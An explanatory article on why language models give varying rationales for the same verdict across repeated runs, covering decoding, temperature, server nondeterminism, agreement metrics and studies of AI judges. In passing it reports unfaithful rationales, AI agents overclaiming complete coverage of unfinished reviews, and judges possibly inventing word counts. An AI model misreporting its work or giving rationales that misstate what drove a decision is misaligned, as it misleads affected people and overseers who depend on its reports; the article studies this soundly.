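# Inconsistent rationales from language models for the same decision

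## How one verdict can come with many rationales

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also make or propose decisions when they screen job applicants, categorize documents or judge the quality of texts. A model's decision is its verdict, and the reasons it writes for that verdict are its rationale, which researchers also call a natural language explanation or self-explanation. A model that receives the same case several times may return the same verdict with a different rationale each time, and a reader who sees only one output cannot tell that the rationale varies.

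In a hypothetical case, an employer uses a language model to screen applications for a technician's job. The model receives one application 50 times, with identical instructions, and must answer "reject" or "advance" and state its main reason. It rejects the applicant every time, but the main reason is a missing certificate in 22 runs, short tenure in earlier jobs in 15, vague project descriptions in 9 and a career gap in 4. Real systems can behave similarly. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, found verdict agreement above 99% in models that audited human-resources texts, while their justifications diverged widely.

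### From scores to sentences

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the procedure. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is a setting called temperature. A separate routine, the decoder, picks one token and appends it to the text. The model then computes scores for the next position from the extended text.

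The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step, so long outputs vary far more than short ones. Suppose that "reject" has a probability of 0.99 at the point where the verdict falls, and that the rationale runs to 60 tokens, with a probability of 0.95 for the likeliest token at every step. The verdict will then be the same in about 99 runs out of 100. The rationale made of the likeliest tokens will appear word for word in 0.95⁶⁰ of the runs, or about 5%. (An unbroken row of 50 rejections is still weaker evidence of certainty than it looks. A model with a 5% chance of advancing the applicant would produce such a row about one time in 13.)

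Much of the variation over 60 tokens is harmless, such as different synonyms or word order, but the choice of token matters far more at a few positions. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), which examined the older model GPT-3.5, proposed that single "forking tokens" can send the rest of a text in a different direction, and found some in unlikely places, such as a space character. *Forking Fast* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which the likely outcome hardly moves for long stretches and then changes sharply, sometimes after one token. In the invented case, the obvious fork comes just after words such as "The main reason is". Everything the model writes later depends on the words it picks there, so "short tenure" leads it to write about employment dates, and "the missing certificate" leads it to write about qualifications.

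### Temperature, and why zero does not guarantee a repeat

A higher temperature spreads probability more evenly over the candidate tokens. In a worked example by Hydari and Iqbal, four tokens keep the same scores while the temperature changes. The leading token has a probability of 0.869 at temperature 0.5, 0.637 at temperature 1, and 0.453 at temperature 2.

The same arithmetic applies to the screening case if we assume for simplicity that one token determines the reason given, and that the frequencies across the 50 runs at temperature 1 exactly match the model's probabilities for that token.

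| Main reason | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing certificate | 60% | 44% | 35% | 100% |
| Short tenure | 28% | 30% | 29% | 0% |
| Vague project descriptions | 10% | 18% | 22% | 0% |
| Career gap | 2% | 8% | 15% | 0% |

Greedy decoding, shown in the last column, always takes the most probable token. Most software does this when a user sets the temperature to zero. The applicant would now be given the certificate as the reason every time. The model's scores are the same ones that produced tenure in 30% of the draws, but the decoder no longer samples from them. A low temperature can therefore make a rationale look settled when the model's distribution is spread over four reasons.

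Even greedy decoding often fails to give the same text twice on commercial servers. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The last digits of a token's score can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Usually this has no visible effect, but it can swap the top two tokens when their scores are nearly equal, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. Once one token changes, the rest of the text may differ too.

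In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines report asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the server's numerical routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This is evidence against the popular explanation that the variation comes from the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work. The deterministic routines are slower. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions.

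Rounding is only one way a server can alter an output. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a provider may also update the model or change the system that runs it, so a user who sends the same request a month later may not be repeating the same experiment. Fixing the seed, the number that makes a decoder's random draws repeat, does not prevent this.

### Verdict first or rationale first

Write x for the application and the instructions, v for the verdict and e for the rationale. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, split the joint probability of verdict and rationale in two ways, one for each order of output:

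Decide-then-explain: p(v, e | x) = p(v | x) · p(e | x, v)

Explain-then-decide: p(v, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(v | x, e)

Elementary probability guarantees that the two products are equal for any single distribution, but not for a deployed model. The model receives different instructions for each order and computes the factors afresh, so the two orders are in effect two different procedures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) traces both orders to early work on natural language explanations. It expresses chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that many models produce before an answer, in the explain-then-decide form.

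The difference matters for what a rationale could possibly report. When the verdict comes first, it is already fixed before the first word of the rationale exists, and the rationale cannot have influenced it. All 50 rationales in the screening case would then follow the same computation, give or take some rounding, and would be 50 accounts of one event. When the rationale comes first, each run puts a different text in front of the verdict, and the overall chance of a rejection is an average over those texts:

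p(v | x) = Σₑ p(e | x) · p(v | x, e)

Fifty rejections in this order would mean that p(reject | x, e) was close to 1 whichever of the four reasons the text had named. Each weakness may have been enough for rejection, or the text may have had no effect on the verdict. The tally fits both possibilities equally well, and distinguishing them requires experiments on the text or its position.

When a model writes a long text before its verdict, variation in that text can also change the verdict. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 judged which of two answers was better on 500 prompts, at temperature zero and on a fixed version of the model, and each set-up was then rerun unchanged. Between runs, 17.7% to 21.2% of the outcomes changed when the model reasoned before its verdict, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% when it returned only the label. Some of the label-only instructions differed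 in other ways too, so the gap is not purely an effect of the reasoning, but it is large enough that the unanimous verdicts in the invented case should not be taken as typical. Close calls accounted for most of the changes. In the default set-up, reruns changed 43.4% of the outcomes that had been exact ties and about 5% of those with the widest margins.

### Rewording, alternative reasons and contradictions

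Some differences between rationales for the same verdict matter much more than others. "The applicant lacks the required certificate" and "No certification is on file" give the same reason in different words. An exact-word comparison would count them as different, but they are the same for almost every practical purpose.

Alternative reasons can all be true. The applicant may lack the certificate, have left three jobs within a year of starting each, and have a career gap. Rationales that each cite a different one of these facts are all accurate, but they give the applicant different explanations for the rejection.

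Finally, rationales can contradict each other or be false. If one rationale cites a missing certificate as a weakness and another cites the same certificate as a strength, at least one of them is false. But a rationale can be false without contradicting any other. If the applicant had listed the certificate on the second page, all 22 rationales that cited its absence would be false, and only checking them against the application would reveal the error.

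People also give different reasons for the same answer. Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, where annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that annotators chose the same label for very different reasons in about 13% of its dataset. *LiTEx* (2025) treats such variation as a sign that several lines of reasoning can be valid. Even one person's reasons can vary. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compared the explanations that the same annotators gave when the evidence was a text and when it was an image. It covered 850 pairs of explanations, all from items where the pattern of disagreement had shifted. In 157 pairs the annotator kept the label but changed the reason, and in 234 both stayed the same. This differs from the screening case, where the reasons vary even though nothing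 has changed.

Alternative reasons are most to be expected when a decision is overdetermined, that is, when two or more reasons would each have produced it alone. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, give a precise version for classifiers that a logical formula can describe. Their example is a college that admits applicants under this rule:

passed the exam AND (applied before OR high grades OR work experience)

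Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are low. Two sets of facts each guarantee his admission: the exam with the earlier application, and the exam with the work experience. Darwiche and Hirth call each of these a sufficient reason, meaning a minimal set of facts that fixes the decision whatever the other facts are. They allow the statement "admitted because ..." only when there is exactly one sufficient reason. Greg has two, so they would not allow it for him. The complete reason for his admission is that he passed the exam and either had applied before or had work experience.

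Now suppose the employer's model in effect rejects anyone who lacks the certificate or has short tenure, and the applicant fails on both counts. Neither the certificate nor longer tenure alone would have changed the outcome. If a form requires one main reason, the decision does not determine which one the model should give, so its answer depends on which token is sampled.

The four reasons might equally have added up, each counting a little against the applicant and none sufficient alone. The rationales would read exactly the same. A language model doesn't come with a formula that shows whether the reasons combined this way, so an investigator has to change the facts in the application and see whether the verdict changes.

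### Consistency, faithfulness and plausibility

Consistency, faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse when describing rationales. Consistency is agreement in content between rationales for the same case and the same verdict. It is reduced by alternative reasons but not by rewording, although the scores in use differ in how they separate the two. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reports what produced the verdict. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

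Greedy decoding could make the screening model perfectly consistent, so that all 50 rationales cite the certificate. They would all be unfaithful if the career gap had driven the rejection. In an overdetermined case, a rationale that names the certificate and one that names short tenure can both be correct but incomplete. But if the verdict came first, "only the certificate mattered" and "only tenure mattered" cannot both be correct, since they describe the same computation. All four reasons are plausible, since they are ordinary grounds for turning down a technician and a recruiter would probably accept any of them.

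Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to establish. Researchers cannot directly observe a model's decision process in a form they could compare with its rationale, so they rely on indirect tests. Sun notes that the conclusions of these tests can vary with the task and the model. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) add in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a single run should not count as definitive evidence of faithfulness, because the next run may produce a different rationale.

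Variation among one model's rationales also differs from what the machine-learning literature calls explanation multiplicity. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) uses that term for separately built models that perform about equally well but yield conflicting explanations, so the explanation depends on which model a developer happened to choose. In the screening case, a single model's explanation varies from run to run.

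Reviewers of automated decisions use rationales because the verdict alone gives them little to examine. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that rationales help people audit a system, find its faults, and understand and contest decisions that affect them. Rationales are less useful for all of these purposes if the reason changes from run to run. An applicant who is told about the certificate may pay for a course, while one who is told about tenure may wait two years before applying again. An auditor looking for discrimination would care most about the career gap, which often follows parental leave or illness. At the rates in the invented case, an auditor who reads one output has an 8% chance of seeing that reason, and one who reads five will still miss it about two times in three.

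## How agreement between rationales is measured

Someone has to identify the main reason in each rationale before producing a tally like the 22, 15, 9 and 4 in the screening case. A researcher who reruns a real model starts with 50 passages of text. Some measures compare the passages directly, while others first reduce each passage to a reason or a set of facts and then count. The same 50 rationales can show high agreement on one measure and low agreement on another.

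### Comparing the texts

The simplest measures count shared words. If A and B are the sets of different words in two rationales, their Jaccard similarity is the number of words that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose all 50 rationales follow one template: "The main reason for rejecting this application for the technician role is the ...", ending in "missing certificate", "short tenure", "vague descriptions" or "career gap". Two rationales with different reasons share 10 of their 14 distinct words and score 0.71. The average score over all 1,225 pairs is 0.80, although the main reasons differ in 69% of them. "No certification is on file" gives the same reason as the template sentence about the certificate, but the two score only 0.06.

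Measures of repeated text have the same weakness. *Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?* (2026), a study of financial markets, counts u distinct texts among n explanations, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Its reuse rate is 1 − u/n, which for the template would be 1 − 4/50, or 92%. The study also uses Self-BLEU, a score for shared sequences of up to four words. Because its explanations concern different events, a high score suggests boilerplate rather than stable reasoning.

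Embeddings reduce the dependence on exact words. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and tends to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b measures how close the directions are:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Researchers usually average the cosine similarity over all pairs of runs. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) put the same 44 questions about one research paper to the model DeepSeek eight times and found an average cosine of 0.664. The average hardly depended on which two runs were compared, but it varied widely by question, reaching 0.921 for factual ones such as the publication reference. A single average over many questions can therefore hide which questions the runs disagree on.

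Cosine scores are also hard to interpret on their own. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared the justifications that different models gave for their ratings of the same texts. Average similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.73 by cosine and from 0.15 to 0.31 by word overlap, depending on the concept being rated. Neither scale has a natural threshold above which two rationales count as giving the same reason. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* that cosine distance can place contradictory claims close together. Numbers can be similarly hard to separate, and Shergadwala needed a very strict threshold to distinguish "155" from "156".

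A related measure looks for unusual runs. It averages the n embeddings to get a central point, the centroid c, and computes each run's distance from it. A common form is:

c = (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ  and  dᵢ = 1 − cos(eᵢ, c)

If an embedding gave each of the four reasons its own perpendicular direction, a certificate rationale would lie 0.23 from the centroid and a career-gap rationale 0.86. The measure would therefore flag the four career-gap runs, which matter most to an auditor looking for discrimination. In *Assessing the Stability of LLM-Generated Explanations in Network Security via Repeated Sampling*, Turner, Gulum and Kantardžić (2026) applied centroid analysis to explanations from four models that each judged 360 network traffic records 30 times. Unstable explanations were often isolated outliers on particular records, which averages did not reveal.

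### Testing for the same meaning

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Language-inference models estimate the probability of this, written p(a ⇒ b). Shukla and colleagues, who propose a score for mathematical reasoning but report no results for it, define the distance between two claims as:

d(a, b) = 1 − ½ [p(a ⇒ b) + p(b ⇒ a)]

Two rationales are equivalent only if each entails the other. "The applicant lacks the certificate and has a career gap" entails "The applicant lacks the certificate", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the two are not equivalent.

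For rationales with several steps, Da, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, describe an earlier measure called chain-of-thought agreement. It checks whether each step in one rationale has a match in the other:

CoTA(a, b) = [Σᵢ maxⱼ E(aᵢ, bⱼ) + Σⱼ maxᵢ E(bⱼ, aᵢ)] / (Nₐ + N_b)

Here Nₐ and N_b are the numbers of steps in the two rationales, and E is 1 if the first step entails the second and 0 otherwise. If one rationale cites the certificate and short tenure, and the other cites the certificate, the career gap and vague descriptions, two of the five steps have a match, so the score is 2/5, or 0.4.

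Entailment can also sort rationales into groups. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other. This test is sometimes too strict. For a question about when a television service was launched, it separated answers that gave the full date from one that gave only the year, although the difference probably did not matter.

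Longer passages are harder to compare because they may agree on some claims and differ on others. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split each passage into claims, write questions that those claims would answer, and test whether the model answers consistently. This method deliberately excludes variation in which facts a passage mentions, but that variation is often what a comparison of rationales needs to measure. A model might confirm in every run that the applicant lacks the certificate and has a career gap, but vary in which of the two it gives as the main reason.

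### Counting facts and reasons

The Jaccard formula also works when A and B are sets of cited facts. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) gave a research system the same query ten times and compared the reports in pairs. The median overlap was about 0.12 for the entities named and just over 0.01 for the web pages cited, so the result depends heavily on what counts as a fact.

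Jaccard also penalizes differences in length. If one rationale cites only the certificate and another cites the certificate, tenure and the career gap, the score is 1/3, even though they don't conflict. The overlap coefficient, which *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports alongside Jaccard, divides by the size of the smaller set instead:

O(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

This gives 1 for the same pair, so a partial account counts as full agreement. Neither formula accounts for order. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) found that models can cite similar sets of top three features but rank them differently, which matters when a form requires one main reason. A short list of possible reasons also inflates both scores. For example, any two rationales that each cite three weaknesses from the same list of four have a Jaccard score of at least 0.5.

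Once each rationale has a single label, the researcher can count how many runs fall into each cluster. In the formulas below, nᵢ is the number of runs in cluster i and n is the total.

| Measure | Formula | Screening case | If all 50 runs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest cluster | max nᵢ / n | 44% | 100% |
| Chance that two different runs agree | Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [n(n − 1)] | 31% | 100% |
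| Entropy over clusters | −Σ (nᵢ/n) log₂(nᵢ/n) | 1.78 bits | 0 bits |
| Average word overlap, using the template | mean of J over all pairs | 0.80 | 1 |

The second row comes from counting the pairs that agree: 231 for the certificate, 105 for tenure, 36 for vague descriptions and 6 for the career gap, or 378 out of 1,225. Entropy measures how unpredictable the reason is. Four equally common reasons would give 2 bits, so 1.78 is close to the maximum for four. (Some authors use natural logarithms, which give 1.23 for the same data.)

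The largest cluster's share is the easiest of these measures to explain, and Shergadwala uses it for the HR audits. However, it ignores how the runs outside that cluster are distributed. If the other 28 runs had each given a different reason, the share would still be 44%, but the entropy would rise to 3.68 bits.

### Comparing reasoning graphs

Two rationales can cite the same facts but connect them differently. Da and colleagues try to capture this difference by asking the model for a graph. Following a few worked examples, the model lists the necessary sub-questions, answers each one, and links the answers into a path from the original question to the conclusion. The answers are the graph's nodes, and the sub-questions are its edges.

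To compare two graphs, the method embeds the text of every node and edge. Replacing one node with another costs 1 minus the cosine of their embeddings, and the same rule applies to edges. Deleting a node costs 1 minus its average cosine with the other nodes in its own graph, so removing a redundant step is cheap and removing a distinctive one is expensive. An algorithm looks for the matching P between the graphs that makes the total cost as low as possible:

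GED(G₁, G₂) = min over P of [substitution costs + deletion costs]

This total is the graph edit distance. The method repeats the comparison for every pair of runs and takes the variance of the distances as its uncertainty score:

U = Var(dᵢⱼ)

Using variance is a weakness because it measures how unequal the distances are, not how large they are. Suppose, for simplicity, that two graphs have a distance of 0 if they give the same main reason and 1 if they don't. The screening case would then score 0.31 × 0.69, or about 0.21. If all 50 runs gave different reasons, every distance would be 1 and the score would be 0, the same as for perfect agreement. Using the average distance would avoid this problem.

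Da and colleagues tested the score against a separate measure of faithfulness, expecting uncertainty to be lower where faithfulness was higher. They report that their method consistently outperformed the alternatives. Their published correlations cover five models on two datasets, and the method had the strongest correlation in the expected direction in six of the ten combinations. For Phi4, the correlation was slightly in the opposite direction on both datasets. The method also depends on the model producing a usable graph, and a graph produced on request may differ from the rationale the model would have given a user.

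### Choosing the runs to compare

A rationale for rejecting an applicant ought to differ from one for advancing them. Suppose that a model rejects in 40 runs, always citing the certificate, and advances in 10, always citing experience. Over all 50 runs, two rationales agree only 67% of the time, but within each verdict they agree every time. The instability is in the verdict, and mixing the runs would count it against the rationales. Shukla and colleagues therefore use only the set K of runs that reached the most common answer. With m runs in K, their stability score is:

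D = 1 − [2 / (m(m − 1))] Σ dᵢⱼ, summed over pairs i < j in K

They give no usable score when fewer than two runs support that answer.

Measuring the effect of a prompt change also requires comparing agreement across the two versions with agreement among reruns of one version. If a researcher rewords the screening prompt and compares one rationale from each version, the main reasons will differ about two times in three even if the rewording has no effect.

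Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show that a model can look biased when a baseline is missing. Swapping the patient's gender changed a model's answer in 14.9% of 919 medical cases, but paraphrasing the case changed it in 14.1%, and the difference was within chance. They treat unchanged reruns as a minimum that a targeted effect should exceed, and prefer a paraphrase of similar size as the main control. Reruns and paraphrases can give very different baselines. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), the standard deviation of score differences was 0.28 to 1.1 percentage points for plain reruns and 5.2 to 21 for rewordings that kept the request the same. Both studies measured answers or scores, but the argument for baselines applies equally to rationales.

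The number of runs also affects the largest cluster's share. With five runs, this share cannot fall below 20%, even if every reason is different. A small sample also tends to overstate the share, because a reason that appears more often than usual by chance is more likely to form the largest cluster. If the true frequencies in the screening case were 44%, 30%, 18% and 8%, a researcher who ran the model five times would find an average largest share of about 56%.

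Shergadwala's figures partly fit this pattern. For a check on word counts in performance reviews, the largest share fell from 33% with 5 runs to 19% with 90. But for a check on file format, it rose from 69% to 88%, which sampling bias cannot explain. The clustering method may explain the rise, because it links neighboring points into chains, and extra runs can connect two clusters that looked separate in a smaller sample.

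Entropy errs in the other direction and makes rationales look more consistent too. Five runs of the screening case would give 1.28 bits on average instead of 1.78, mainly because they miss the rarer reasons. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed this underestimation for short answers to questions. One correction uses f₁, the number of clusters seen exactly once, to estimate how many clusters exist in total. If k is the number seen so far:

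Estimated clusters = kn / (n − f₁)

If ten runs give four different reasons, two of which appear only once, the formula estimates that there are five reasons in all. The formula fails when every run gives a different reason, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with a second estimate based on entailment. Their adjusted entropy had a lower error than the standard one in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, measured against a reference from 100 samples. The chance that two different runs agree needs no such correction because its estimate is right on average with two or more runs, although it is still noisy in small samples.

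### Consistency across related cases

The measures so far all compare rationales for a single case, so they don't detect conflicts between a rationale and the model's answers to related questions. A model could explain 50 times that sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, and score perfectly on every measure, yet deny that penguins can fly. Similarly, in the screening case, a model could always cite the missing certificate when rejecting one applicant but advance another for the same job who also lacks it.

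Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, introduced a measure for this, which they call simulation precision. A language model reads the rationale e and writes related questions. A person, or another model standing in for one, decides what answer the rationale implies for each question, using ordinary human knowledge to fill gaps. Questions to which the rationale implies no answer are dropped, leaving a set C. The score is the share of the remaining questions on which the model's actual answer o(x′) matches the implied answer h(x′):

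Precision = (1/|C|) Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)], summed over x′ in C

The term 1[...] equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If a rationale implies answers to eight questions and the model gives six of those answers, its precision is 75%. To test the measure, the researchers made a model justify answers it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect rationales that clearly don't fit the model's behavior.

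In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) call the same quantity "consistency" and use it to assess a training method. An observer might have guessed the answers without the rationale, so a high score does not show that the rationale helped. To account for this, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares observers' predictions before and after they see the rationale.

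### Checking the measuring tools against human labels

Most of these scores depend on software that labels the rationales, and the software can make mistakes. A string rule that searches for "certificate" would label "The certificate is in order, but tenure is short" as citing the certificate, when the reason given is tenure. Language models handle such sentences better but make other errors. These errors can change the score. If a screening model cited the certificate in all 50 runs, the entropy should be 0, but it would be about 0.63 bits if the extractor mislabeled one rationale in ten and spread its errors evenly over the other three reasons.

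The usual way to check a language model's labels is to have people label a sample of the same explanations. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used a language model to sort explanations by whether they disclosed an influence on the answer. Three annotators independently labeled 500 of them, and the model matched their majority label in 93.6% of cases. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a similar judge matched human labels in only 80% of 100 cases and often missed disclosures. The researchers reran two of their tests on a stricter set of cases to see whether those errors affected the conclusions, and the overall trends held.

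A raw match rate can flatter a tool when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A model's agreement with human observers can be judged against the observers' agreement with one another. In the 2023 study of simulation precision, GPT-4's kappa with humans on general-knowledge questions was 0.486, close to the 0.504 among the humans, while GPT-3's was 0.339. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies, the kappa among humans was only 0.265. A tool can therefore match the human standard even on a task where people often disagree about the right label.

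Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much an unvalidated choice of tool can affect the result. Three tools checked whether each of 10,276 reasoning texts acknowledged a planted hint that had changed the model's answer. A set of string rules found acknowledgment in 74.4% of the texts, the same rules backed by a panel of language models in 82.6%, and a single language-model judge in 69.7%. One model ranked first of 12 under the rules with the panel but seventh under the single judge.

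Much of the gap arose because the string rules accepted any mention of the hint, whereas the single judge assessed whether the answer depended on it. Among texts with hints designed to elicit sycophancy, 883 satisfied the rules and panel but not the single judge, and only 2 did the reverse. The companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), compared the tools with each other instead of with hand-labeled examples. This comparison can show where the tools disagree but not which one is right, and it misses errors that the tools share.

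Extractors can also vary from run to run. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a language model read the same court judgments twice, at temperature zero with a fixed seed, and listed the legal issues in each. The lists from the two runs had an F1 score of 78.3%, where F1 is twice the number of shared items divided by the combined length of the lists. The model's agreement with a human expert was about the same. Rerunning an extractor on a fixed set of rationales shows how much variation it adds, but detecting errors it repeats every time requires comparing its output with human labels.

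## Repeated runs of the identical input

A repeated-run test gives a model the same input many times and compares the outputs, so any difference between two rationales must come from sampling or from the server that runs the model. Shergadwala's study of HR texts is one such test.

### Auditing HR texts 90 times

Shergadwala studied whether one language model can reliably check that another has followed its instructions, using two made-up HR products. The first turned notes about an employee into a performance review, and the second turned a worker's history into a "career vision statement". A model invented 50 employees for the first product and 30 for the second. Four other models then each wrote a text for every employee, for a total of 320.

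The same four models served as judges: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and the much smaller DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B. Each judge assessed every text 90 times at temperature zero, for a total of 115,200 assessments. The judges answered 15 yes-or-no questions for each product, such as whether a review stayed within 200 words or had a constructive tone. They had to write a brief justification before each answer.

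The verdicts hardly changed between runs, with average agreement between 99.30% and 99.99%, depending on the product and on whether the questions were factual or about style. The clearest exception was the smallest judge, whose agreement fell to 88.6% on a question that combined two conditions.

To compare the justifications, Shergadwala reduced each one to a "fingerprint". For questions about length, a rule extracted the number of words the judge reported. For questions about specific wording, it usually extracted whatever the judge put in quotation marks. For the rest, it kept the whole statement, minus punctuation and common words. An embedding model turned the fingerprints into vectors, and a clustering algorithm grouped those that were nearly identical. The score for each question is the share of runs in the largest cluster, calculated separately for each text and judge and then averaged.

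| Question put to the judge | Content of the fingerprint | Share of runs in the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Is the review at most 200 words long? | Number | 19% |
| Does the vision statement meet its word limit? | Number | 30% |
| Is the vision statement action-oriented? | Whole statement | 35% |
| Does the review avoid absolute terms such as "always"? | Whole statement | 47% |
| Does the review contain exactly the two required fields? | Whole statement | 72% |
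| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | Whole statement | 83% |
| Does the review include at least two of the project examples? | Quotation | 96% |
| Does the section on growth begin with the set phrase? | Quotation | 99% |

Shergadwala suggests that reasons vary where the evidence is open-ended. A set phrase appears in one place, so a judge confirming its presence can quote only that phrase. An action-oriented statement contains many suitable verbs, so a judge may cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next. The form of the justification can also vary. A judge confirming that a review has the two required fields can name them or just state that all the fields are there. This explanation fits the top and bottom of the table well, but Shergadwala proposed it after seeing the results, and the experiment did not vary the amount of available evidence while holding the rest of the question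 fixed.

The low scores also do not separate justifications that cite different evidence from justifications that contradict each other. One run may cite "transform" and another "lead", and both words may be good evidence of an action-oriented style. But a text has only one word count, so if a judge reports 185 words in one run and 192 in another, at least one of the two justifications is false.

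The experiment does not establish Shergadwala's view that the judges made up these counts after the fact to support a verdict of "yes". The judges wrote the justification before the answer, and both 185 and 192 are under the limit of 200. A judge that estimated the length inaccurately, and based its verdict on whether that estimate was under the limit, would also produce unstable numbers and stable verdicts. Shergadwala recommends counting words with ordinary code and using language models to judge only what code cannot check, which is sound advice under either explanation.

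### How much of the variation is real

The clustering threshold is the main reason to doubt the results in the middle of the table. Shergadwala chose a strict threshold to tell similar numbers apart, but used the same one for sentences. It could easily count "The verbs are dynamic and forward-looking" and "It uses energetic language about future steps" as two different reasons.

The full results are consistent with this concern. Across both products, the ten questions scored on quotations average 92%, while the 18 scored on whole statements, which have many more words that can differ, average 63%. All 14 questions about tone and style are scored on whole statements, so the study cannot separate the effect of open-ended evidence from the effect of a longer fingerprint. Human labels for a sample of the justifications would have helped, but the study has none. The results for word counts are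 more reliable because a judge cannot paraphrase a number such as 185.

The judges' verdicts on whether the headline of a vision statement began with an active verb agreed 99.80% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two ratings, was only 0.523. Shergadwala attributes the gap to lopsided answers, which are known to lower kappa, and prefers Gwet's AC1, which was 0.996. That choice is reasonable, but lopsided answers also suggest that the judges faced few of the close calls on which verdicts tend to change.

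The result has other limits. The four judges date from 2024 and 2025, and Shergadwala tested only one wording of the judging prompt. The published scores are averages over all the judges, so readers cannot tell from them whether one judge gave steady reasons while the others did not. The judges checked texts against writing instructions, a different task from deciding whom to hire. Shergadwala works for Workday, which sells HR software and so has a commercial interest in the subject, though the paper does not evaluate the company's products and its findings do little to promote automated audits.

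### Newer models and the choice of a main reason

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models and found steadier rationales, but with a weak point. The prompt asked the model who or what had written a given text, and required a numbered list of every major feature that pointed to an answer, with a quotation for each. The model then had to weigh the evidence, name the decisive factor or factors, and give its verdict.

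The researchers had models judge the same 200 texts three times. The lists of evidence were very similar from run to run, with an F1 score of 0.94 for Gemini 4 Argon and 0.93 for Claude Opus 5.5. The scores for the decisive factors were lower, at 0.79 and 0.72. Desai and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared different models, which mostly cited the same evidence and interpreted it in the same way but agreed less about which piece was decisive.

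In the screening case, this would correspond to a model that lists the missing certificate, the short tenure and the career gap in nearly every run, but varies in which one it calls the main reason. The distinction may also help explain Shergadwala's low scores. A judge asked for a brief justification has to select from the evidence, and its selection can vary even if it would list the same evidence every time when asked for all of it. This is only a possibility, because the two studies differ in their models, tasks and methods of matching rationales, but it does suggest that asking for a single reason produces more variation than asking for a full list.

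### How stable the verdicts are

A model can give different rationales for the same verdict only when the verdict is stable, and results vary on how often that happens. At one end of the range, about a fifth of the outcomes changed on a rerun in Yorke's tests of GPT-4.1. At the other end, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge 774 reports by AI agents that had not finished a review. Claude assessed each report eight times, deciding whether it admitted the gap, left it out or claimed complete coverage, and gave the same verdict all eight times for 705 reports (91.1%). Of the other 69, 43 were split between leaving out the gap and claiming complete coverage, two categories that are not sharply separated.

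Disagreement was similarly concentrated in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times at temperature zero, and its verdict never changed for 40 of them. For the other ten, two randomly chosen runs disagreed about a third of the time. The average disagreement rate over all 50 pairs was 6.4%, which describes neither group well.

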